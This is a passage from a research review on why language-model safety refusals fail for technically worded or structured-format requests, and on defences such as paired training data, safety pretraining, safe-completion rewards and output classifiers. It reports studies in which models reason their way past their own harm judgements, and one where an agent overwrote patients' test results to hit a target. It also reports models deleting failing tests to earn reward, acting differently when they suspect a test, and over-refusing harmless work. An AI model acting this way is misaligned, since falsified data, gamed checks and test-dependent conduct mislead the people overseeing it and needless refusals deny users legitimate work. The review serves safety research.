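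Counting missing answers as safe can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that VibeThinker-3B, a model trained to reason, often gave no final answer, and that 18.3% of the answers it did give on one test were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered that figure to 11.7%.

A test of technical requests should also separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task. The developers could write each request in four versions: a plain question, a technical question, a record with plain field names and a record with technical ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model reveals 10, 15, 25 and 30 endings. Technical wording adds 5 endings whether the request is for an answer or a record, while asking for a record adds 15. Comparing only the first and last versions would wrongly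 suggest that the wording caused the whole difference of 20. Chu and colleagues changed the task while keeping their passages fixed, and the WMDP format study changed the form of the answer while keeping its questions fixed, but neither varied the technical vocabulary.

Someone has to check that each plain request and its technical rewrite ask for the same thing, because the rewrite can easily become vaguer or ask for a less dangerous detail. Harmless pairs show whether technical wording changes how the model treats harmful requests in particular or makes it more willing to answer any request.

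The exact version of the model also matters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of a persuasion technique, collected its conversations in August 2026. Eight of its nine model names did not point to a fixed version, so it warns that repeating the work would test whatever versions were running at the time of the repeat.

### Rewording the same requests

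An older study, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), comes much closer to this design. It contains 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and rewords each one in 20 ways, including one that uses technical terms. All eight models tested complied more often with the technical versions than with the originals. The final column below, calculated from the published changes, shows the average change across six writing styles, including slang, misspellings and technical terms.

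| Model | Original requests | Change with technical terms | Average change, six writing styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 points | +9.5 points |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 points | +3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 points | +4.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 points | +4.5 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 points | +2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 points | +4.0 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 points | +6.2 points |
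| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 points | +6.3 points |

This is better evidence that technical wording has an effect than anything in Bugaud's study, because each model received the same requests in both forms. The effect is much smaller than the 71-point range between Bugaud's subjects. But this evidence concerns vocabulary in ordinary requests, and the models are now old.

The judge scored each response as either fulfilling the request or refusing it, so nonsensical responses counted as refusals. This affected the results most for requests in code or cipher, which most of the models could not understand. If some models also struggled with specialist terms, they were more willing to help with the technical versions than these figures suggest.

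The evidence for newer models is less direct. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* applied the same rewordings to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Compared with the original requests, average compliance across the six writing styles was 2.3 points higher for GPT-5.5, 1.7 for Sonnet 5 and 0.4 for Opus 4.8. GPT-4o's average increase in 2024 was 9.5 points, so the newer models seem less sensitive to changes in style.

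A model with a small average effect can still be strongly affected by technical terms. Technical terms alone raised Gemma 7B's compliance by 17 points, but its average increase was only 3.3 points because some other styles reduced compliance. For GPT-5.5, the largest effect of any of the 20 rewordings was 9.0 points, from slang, so technical terms can't have added more than that. Some of the persuasive rewordings had much larger effects on the two Claude models, so their maximum puts only a loose limit on how much technical terms could have added.

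The original and reworded requests may also have been scored slightly differently, which makes differences of one or two percentage points hard to interpret. The choice of judge matters even more. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of the original requests according to Claude Haiku 4.5, but complied with 17.0% according to the judge built for *SORRY-Bench*, so researchers can't compare a plain-wording rate from one judge with a technical-wording rate from the other.

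Meguimtsop and Acuna changed one feature of a request at a time. Of the 200 requests they selected, Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote 160 and refused to rewrite 40. A second model checked the rewrites, and the researchers kept the 116 that made the intended change and preserved the other important features. They gave the original and edited requests to the same eight models.

| Change to the request | Number of requests | Refusal before | Refusal after |
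|---|---|---|---|
| From an instruction to a question about whether the act is acceptable | 32 | 52.0% | 88% |
| Stating the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| Stating what the user stands to gain | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| From a goal of misleading others to one of improving the document | 13 | 44.2% | 41% |

The first change had by far the largest effect, but it also changed the task. A model asked whether something is acceptable can say no, which looks much like a refusal. The last change is the closest to technical wording because it makes misconduct sound like routine editing. It lowered refusal by only 3 points, and with 13 requests the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise.

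Many of Bugaud's requests also include a claimed role, and its effect needs to be tested separately. Bugaud suggests that a claim of authority may make a model less likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they added a lawyer's or court adviser's role to 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Refusals rose significantly in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, while Qwen3 8B rarely refused with or without the role.

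The effect also appeared with real legal texts. When the researchers asked Llama to extract information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments in English, it refused 18.8% of the time without the role and 69.0% with it. These were small models and harmless requests, so a claimed role might still make a larger model more willing to help with harmful ones. But Bugaud's explanation can't assume that authority always lowers refusal.

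The requested action may matter more than the role or the topic. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) divided 147 harmful requests into a topic, an action and a phrase asking for detail. They tested every combination of these parts, replacing or removing the ones left out, and measured how often models agreed to fetch a web page for the task. Across seven open models, the action changed this rate by an average of 19 percentage points, the topic by 8 and the request for detail by 7.

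The average covers a wide range, from 40.1 points for Llama 3.2 3B to an effect in the opposite direction for Mistral 7B. Replacing a harmful action with a neutral one also changes what the user wants, so the 19 points are not an effect of wording. They suggest that the requested action considerably affects what models do, and that action was one of the things that changed between Bugaud's scenarios. A model can also fetch and read a page but still decline to write the harmful answer.

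## Whether models recognise the harm and carry on

Suppose the film website's model receives a record with fields for the final location, the surviving characters and the narrator's closing words. No single field is for the ending, but together they reveal it. If the model fills them all in, the completed record doesn't show whether it failed to recognise that they give away the ending or recognised this and carried on.

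The two failures need different remedies. Let n be the chance that the model notices the problem, and c the chance that it carries on after noticing. If it always completes a record when it notices nothing wrong, the chance that it gives away the ending is:

(1 − n) + n × c

A model that notices 30% of the time and carries on in 10% of those cases gives away 73% of endings. Teaching it to notice 90% of the time would cut that to 19%. But if a model already notices 90% of the time and carries on in 80% of those cases, it gives away 82% of endings, and teaching it to notice every time would only cut that to 80%. This second model needs to learn to stop when it notices, or to have less reason to continue.

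Researchers can search a model's written reasoning or internal activations for signs that it recognised the harm, or they can ask it separately whether the request is harmful. These methods sometimes give conflicting results.

### Pressure to finish the task

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A model earns a reward for finishing a task and usually nothing for abandoning it, so it may learn to keep going when it should stop. It may also learn to pass the check without doing the work properly, for example by deleting a test its program fails. A blank required field looks much like a failed test, so a model trained this way has a reason to fill it in.

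Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models under this kind of pressure in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. The models worked as agents on 40 multi-step tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. Without evidence, MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them.

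GPT-5.5 committed deliberate violations in 21.2% of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs. Each task came in two versions, one ordering the agent to reach the target and one only stating the target. The average violation rate, calculated from the published figures, was 33.5% with the order and 29.2% without it, so the order made little difference. Both versions included the target, so the results don't show how many violations came from the pressure to meet it.

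The models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards. Similarly, the models in Bugaud's study often named a harm in an audit and then helped to cause it. In both studies the researchers asked for these judgements, so the judgements are weak evidence that the models noticed the harm when they acted.

Pressure can also build without a demanding target. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents planning trips met fewer of their constraints when the task was longer or their tools were less reliable. They broke the user's explicit requirements more readily than common-sense ones. *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which uses a similar experimental framework, suggests that agents mistake a justified refusal for failure. If so, they fail to stop when they should, but an agent that breaks a requirement late in a long task may instead have lost track of it.

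Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* that coding agents sometimes produced material as part of a task that they refused to produce when asked directly. Every system tested did so in at least one configuration. The researchers caution that their results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

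A model can notice harm and carry on only if it can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this happens in three small chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They measured each model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last marker that chat software adds between the request and the model's answer.

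At each point, they compared the activations for a request, h, with two averages. H was the average for harmful requests that the model refused, and B the average for harmless requests that it answered:

score = cos(h, H) − cos(h, B)

A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful requests the model refused. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model later answered still scored mostly as harmful, and harmless requests that it later refused scored mostly as harmless. Just before the model responded, the pattern had reversed, and the scores matched whether it would refuse.

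The markers seem to help trigger refusal. When the researchers removed them, Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by less.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request by subtracting averages, as for the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, they asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the models' judgement of the requests, while the refusal direction mainly made them say no.

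This shows that models can recognise harm and carry on, but not that this is how they usually fail. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the score at the end of the request correctly classified 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. More than 40% of the mistakes in each of those last two models may therefore have been failures to notice the harm. These percentages depend on using zero as the dividing line, and the researchers accept that another value might work better. They also found that some persuasive rewordings made the models represent harmful requests as harmless.

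Recognising harm may not be enough to make a model refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but this was much less effective in the other two models than strengthening the refusal signal directly.

None of these requests was for a database record or a simulation. The closest evidence on formats comes from the multiple-choice study by Epifantsev and colleagues, who measured only the refusal direction. Their low readings could mean that the models no longer represented the questions as harmful, or that they still did but had no tendency to refuse. Measuring the harmfulness direction as well, on the same questions, would show which explanation is right.

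### Harm that a model has to infer

The best evidence that models can fail to notice harm comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, a February 2026 study of 15 models. When a long text stated a harmful aim explicitly, at least 95% of responses were safe on average. When the models had to infer the same aim from scattered parts, an average of 55% of responses were safe with no surrounding text and 42% in the longest texts.

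Safety training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. SafePATH and STAR-1, the two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were safe whenever the aim was explicit. When the models had to infer the aim, 18% of SafePATH's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were unsafe, compared with about 66% of the original model's.

The models could piece together the scattered aim, but they seem not to have checked whether it was harmful. When the aim was harmless, GPT-oss-20b worked it out at least 95% of the time. And a model could hardly have fulfilled a harmful aim without piecing it together first.

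The study also sorted 900 of GPT-oss-20b's responses, across three levels of reasoning effort, by what the model wrote in its reasoning. The final column below is calculated from the other figures, on the assumption that the model recognised the harm whenever it responded safely.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Unsafe, harm not recognised | Unsafe despite a warning | Carried on after recognising harm |
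|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% | 23% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 12% |

At low reasoning effort, most failures happened because the model did not notice the harm. More reasoning raised the chance of noticing, n, from about 27% to about 87%. It also seems to have reduced the chance of carrying on after noticing, c, from 74% to 12%. These estimates rest on a generous assumption, because the study counted incomplete harmful answers as safe, and a model that had not noticed the harm may have written some of those.

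A model is more likely to have to infer the harm in a simulation with dozens of settings, none of them alarming alone, than in a database record with plainly named fields. Failure to notice the harm may therefore be a larger part of the problem in simulations than in single records, though the study tested neither.

### What written reasoning can show

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with a different kind of prompt. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on 2,000 prompts from a collection that tests whether models resist attempts to get past their safety training. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the harm while reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

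Those figures probably overstate how often models recognise harm and carry on. In 57.0% of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 had recognised the harm, it decided that a warning would be enough. In another 40.9%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, so it may no longer have considered the request harmful when it answered. If only the warning cases count as clear failures to stop, they make up about 53% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers.

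Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found signs that models can recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way into answering it. They tested reasoning models that had received extra training on harmless material in subjects such as maths and programming. On 313 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. Between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that argued away the harm. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful.

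In one of these models, s1.1-7B, the internal signal of harm weakened as the model made up innocent reasons for a request. When Yong and Bach strengthened the signal again, the model began refusing again. Because the model had detected the harm at first, training it to detect harm sooner might not help unless the signal also stayed strong through the rest of its reasoning.

The results also complicate the argument about rewards, because some models trained only on worked examples, without any reinforcement learning, also argued away harm. Training only on useful work may be enough to make a model more compliant, even without a reward for finishing tasks.

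Both failures appear in *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine models 90 computer tasks designed to invite careless actions. GPT-4.1 wrote only about where to click while copying a threatening message it was supposed to post. In another task, o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 called a request unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had asked.

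Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced such behaviour, from 84.4% to 44.4% of tasks for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. The agents may therefore have carried on partly because they had not noticed the harm, as in Chu and colleagues' test of reminders to check a passage. But the instruction also told them to consider whether to proceed, so it could have helped them stop as well as notice. Shayegani and colleagues found that agents with these instructions sometimes described the danger more clearly and still carried on.

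A model's written reasoning may not show whether it has recognised harm. The model may represent a request as harmful internally without writing anything about it. When it does write a sentence about harm, that sentence may be a pattern learned in safety training that has little effect on the answer. To find out whether such sentences affect the answer, researchers have to change them and see what the model does next.

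### Believing that the task is a test

Zhuang and Aranguri made this kind of change in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (August 2026). They studied remarks in which Qwen3-32B wrote that the user might be testing it. They chose the 55 harmful prompts that drew the most such remarks and collected 500 responses to each. GPT-5-mini then sorted the responses by the purpose Qwen attributed to the test.

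| What Qwen3-32B wrote | Responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| The user is testing something unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% |
| The user is testing its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |

When the researchers gave each prompt equal weight, the model complied 57.3% of the time if it suspected a capability test and 25.2% if it suspected a safety test. The 32-point gap fits the argument about pressure to finish, since a model has to complete the task to pass a capability test but refuse it to pass a safety test.

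A request to configure a simulation in a strict format could easily look like a capability test. But the study's prompts were harmful requests written in the style of attempts to get past safeguards, not ordinary simulation work. The model refused more often when it suspected a capability test than when it mentioned no test, so the study gives no reason to think that this suspicion makes a model more compliant.

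To check whether the remarks affected the answers, Zhuang and Aranguri took responses that had not mentioned a test, from 52 of the prompts, inserted a sentence about testing into the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 48.8% of the time after a sentence about testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% after a general remark about being tested, and 70.7% after one about testing its ability to refuse. Parts of the paper's text give the direction of these changes backwards, but its full list of refusal rates is clear.

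The sentence about refusing is an obvious hint, so the 22-point gap between the extremes is probably larger than a more natural remark would cause. Still, 10 of the 11 specific sentences shifted refusal in the expected direction, and a second model, OLMo 3 32B Think, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers learned less from removing a remark about testing, because Qwen wrote a similar remark again in about two-thirds of the new continuations, usually in the next sentence. The prompt and the earlier reasoning had apparently already made this likely. Although an inserted sentence can change what a model does, a sentence that the model writes unprompted may result from whatever also determines its answer.

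### Telling the two failures apart

A test of technical requests would therefore have to do more than read the model's reasoning or question it afterwards. Researchers could give a model the same harmful record several times and make one change at a time:

| Measurement or change | If the model fails to notice | If it notices and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the harmfulness signal as it fills in each field | The signal stays low | The signal is high |
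| State plainly what the completed record would reveal | Refusals rise sharply | Refusals change little |
| Strengthen the harmfulness signal | Refusals rise sharply | Refusals change little |
| Let it submit an incomplete record without penalty | It still completes the record | It leaves fields blank or declines |

The researchers would need to measure the signal at every field, because a signal that started high and fell as the model worked would point to the change of mind that Yong and Bach observed.

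Meguimtsop and Acuna added the facts that a misleading document would hide, which came close to stating the content plainly. Refusals rose, so some of the models' earlier help may have come from failing to notice the harm. Even with those facts included, though, the models still did not refuse about a third of the requests.

Every change would also need a trial on harmless records, in case the model had only become more cautious.

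## What would close the gap, and what it costs

The film website has several ways to stop its model giving away endings. It could add database records to the safety training, or keep plot summaries out of the text the model learns from. It could also check each record before an editor sees it, or set up special accounts for editors who need the endings.

The right choice depends partly on what went wrong. New training examples should help most if the old ones covered too few tasks. A field for declining should help most if the record's format makes the model less likely to refuse. Special accounts make sense if many of the requests are legitimate. A check on the finished record could work in any of these cases, but it will sometimes block harmless work.

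### Pairing harmful requests with harmless lookalikes

Developers can write safety examples for any tasks that the existing ones left out. But a model trained only on refusals for a task may learn to refuse the task altogether, as Llama 1 largely did with summarising in the experiment by Fu, Xiao and colleagues. So developers also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

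*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 requests and answers. It contains direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests that sound harmful, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests written in the same disguised style. The researchers mixed 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 ordinary ones to train Llama-2-7B, then repeated the training without some of the groups.

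| Safety examples used | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Refused disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

When trained without the harmless lookalikes, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests, but only 10.0% of the safe direct prompts in XSTest, close to the 8.8% it refused after training on all four groups. It had apparently learned to treat the disguised style as a sign of harm. A developer who added only harmful database records to the training data could get a model that refuses harmless ones too.

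The results also support the coverage view, because training on direct requests gave little protection against disguised ones. But Llama 2 is now old, and the disguised test requests came from the same process as the training examples. The test included only 250 harmless disguised requests, so the 1.6% refusal rate is four refusals. The study did not measure database records or simulation inputs separately.

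Later work suggests that this protection can be fragile. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that safety training that included WildJailbreak cut small models' harmful compliance almost to zero. They then trained the models on school maths problems, and harmful compliance in the model with ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. That implies a rate of about 10% before the maths training, so the original protection was probably weaker than reported.

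Yong and Bach saw a similar loss after training reasoning models on harmless material. A company that adapts a model for its own data work could therefore weaken the model's refusals, even if its training data contains no harmful examples.

### Changing what the model reads first

Maini and colleagues' main proposal was to start earlier, with the text from which a model first learns to predict words. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated them differently according to the score:

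- For pages scoring 1 to 3, another model rewrote the text to keep the facts and add context. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. They also used these to produce articles explaining why such conduct is wrong.
- They inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, software could discard the possible continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

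They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, gave them all safety training, and then trained them on the maths problems.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful compliance after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral articles added as well | 20.0% |
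| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing all the risky text made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a five-point difference in one small model is weak evidence for it. They also credit the moral articles with the largest gain, although the refusals reduced compliance more (8.5 points versus 5.1).

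The articles are still relevant to the coverage view because they teach the model about harm outside conversations, but the study did not test whether this helps with database records.

Removing dangerous knowledge would have a clear advantage over teaching refusal, because a model can't reveal information it never learned, whatever the format. Maini and colleagues' rewriting deliberately keeps the facts, so it doesn't provide this protection. Even a model with no dangerous knowledge could still translate or polish dangerous text that a user supplied.

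Changing the pretraining text also means training a new model from scratch, which is much more expensive than adding safety examples to an existing one. The effect on harmless requests is unclear because the paper's introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but its results section describes no such loss on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

### Training models to consider consequences

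Another explanation for the gap is that models react to how dangerous a request sounds, not to what would happen if they fulfilled it. Wu, Quan and colleagues call this consequence-blindness in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025). For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program, but answer a harmful request that is worded calmly.

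The researchers wrote 600 requests in sets of four to measure this. Each request had a background sentence that sounded either risky or safe, followed by a question whose answer would be either harmful or harmless. The most useful requests are those where how the background sounds doesn't match how harmful the answer would be. A safe-sounding request with a harmful answer closely resembles a harmful database task with dry field names.

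All 12 open models tested had trouble with harmful requests that sound safe and harmless requests that sound alarming. Gemma-3-12B complied with 68.6% of the first kind and refused 18.5% of the second. Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem, complying with 17.9% of the first kind and refusing 64.6% of the second.

Wu and colleagues then built a training set of 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasoned about the consequences of each request before answering. For comparison, they made two other versions from the same requests, one with ordinary safety reasoning and one with no reasoning.

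| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| No reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

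Training on consequences greatly reduced harmful compliance, but it doubled over-refusal in Qwen and tripled it in Mistral. On this test, Wu and colleagues' claim that their method reduces over-refusal is true only in comparison with the other two kinds of training. On XSTest, the share of safe prompts that Qwen answered rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, while Mistral's fell from 70.7% to 67.9%.

Thinking about consequences improved each of the four rates in the table by less than five percentage points compared with ordinary safety reasoning. Most of the fall in harmful compliance came from giving the models more safety training of any kind.

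Telling a model to consider consequences had a similar drawback. Like the content-check instruction that Chu and colleagues tested, it reduced harmful compliance without any training. Qwen's compliance with direct harmful requests fell from 35.3% to 6.3%, but it also answered fewer safe XSTest prompts (50.0%, down from 65.6%).

The name "consequence-blindness" may also be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations, and in the middle layers it could distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones almost perfectly, even when the background sentence suggested the opposite. The necessary information seems to have been present in the model without always affecting its responses, so teaching it more about consequences may not be enough.

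When a simulation has many settings, the model would first have to work out what they produce together. Models often fail to do this when a harmful aim is only implied.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. In the new method, the model gets a score for what it actually writes:

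reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A safe answer can earn a high reward by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. On the film website, with invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| The model's response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
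| A full record that reveals the ending | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A record without the ending and a note explaining why | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

This method assumes that safety training failed mainly because it judged requests instead of outputs. A harmful record should score as badly as a harmful paragraph, however the request is worded. But the model still learns only from the tasks in its training, so developers would need to include tasks that produce records.

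To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with the new method. They compared the two on about 9,000 safety-related prompts taken from ChatGPT use. The new version was safer on requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests overall, though the new version was slightly worse on those about illegal activity.

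Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the old one in 30%. Although OpenAI ran the study on its own models, it is better evidence on the balance between safety and usefulness than Wu and colleagues provide, because it used real prompts and human judges.

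The difference between GPT-5 and the older o3 was larger in some tests. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may account for only part of the difference.

Other researchers also find the idea of rewarding partial help appealing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, still with a firm limit on what the model will provide.

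Partial help is harder to give in a record with a strict format. In conversation, a model can replace exact figures with a general explanation, but it can't do that in a field that accepts only a number. The training also scores only the user's prompt and the model's final response, so if a model saved a harmful record to a file and then replied that the file was ready, the score would not reflect the harm.

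If GPT-5.2 was still trained this way, Chu and colleagues' results suggest that the method has not resolved how a model should handle harmful text supplied by a user.

### Checking what the model writes

Companies can also add an output classifier, a separate model that checks what the main model has written. It can block a harmful record whether the main model failed to detect the harm or detected it and wrote the record anyway.

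*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. Its developers started with written rules about what the model may and may not provide. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and the developers used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The answer classifier estimates the risk after every token, so it can stop an answer before the model finishes it.

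In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model protected by classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to obtain harmful information, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also caused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic to be refused and increased computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype also held up well in more than 3,000 hours of human testing but refused far more requests than the later version.

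Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with one that reads the answer together with the request. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the request. "The gardener" is harmless if someone asked who planted the roses in a mystery novel, but it gives away the ending if they asked who committed the murder.

To save compute, the new system first checks the main model's activations, which the model has already computed. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds computation but doesn't necessarily cause a refusal.

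| System | Computing cost compared with the rebuilt first system | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing required. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.05% also covers all refused traffic, so it may include some requests the system was right to refuse.

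The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious failure in the final system. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four, so some of the improvement could be luck. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the approach would handle threats or fraud, where whether a text is acceptable depends more on how people use it.

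### Checking files and records as well as replies

A model doing technical work may write most of its output outside the chat. Suppose someone at the film website asks it to add 500 records to a database. The model saves them and replies, "The records are ready." A check of this reply alone would let through every ending in the records.

The check therefore has to read each record before the software saves it or passes it on. It also has to read fields together, because an ending may be clear only from several fields combined. For a large simulation, that could mean checking several files at once. Reading more text takes more computing, and waiting for a complete record delays the user.

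If the service stops an answer halfway through a JSON record, the incomplete record will probably cause an error in the program that receives it, whereas a person could still read half a paragraph. The service should report that it stopped the task, or the program may treat the error as a technical fault and resend the request.

Classifiers can catch harmful requests for documents as well as harmful questions. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifiers flagged a request to draft a grant application for risky virus research, even though the user had not asked for laboratory instructions.

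A classifier can't stop a harmful file that the software never sends it, so a company has to make sure that all the relevant traffic reaches its classifiers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### The cost of false alarms

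Even an accurate check can stop far more legitimate work than harmful work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100,000 data tasks and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its check catches 95% of the harmful tasks and wrongly stops 1% of the legitimate ones:

| Invented results | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate tasks | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

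The check blocks about ten legitimate tasks for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful tasks would barely change that ratio, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would cut the number of blocked legitimate tasks to about 50.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide frequent false alarms for one group. Most chatbot users never ask about viruses, but a biologist may do so all day. Anthropic accepted this problem when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

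Outside tests on technical subjects found much higher refusal rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of long computer tasks, the model refused about 35% of them, and the safeguards sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. These tests used the model as Anthropic first released it, so the results may not apply to later versions.

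Anthropic later explained that it had expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. That may be a reasonable choice for biological weapons, but it would be much harder to defend for a classifier that stopped moderators from labelling insults, since a missed insult does far less damage.

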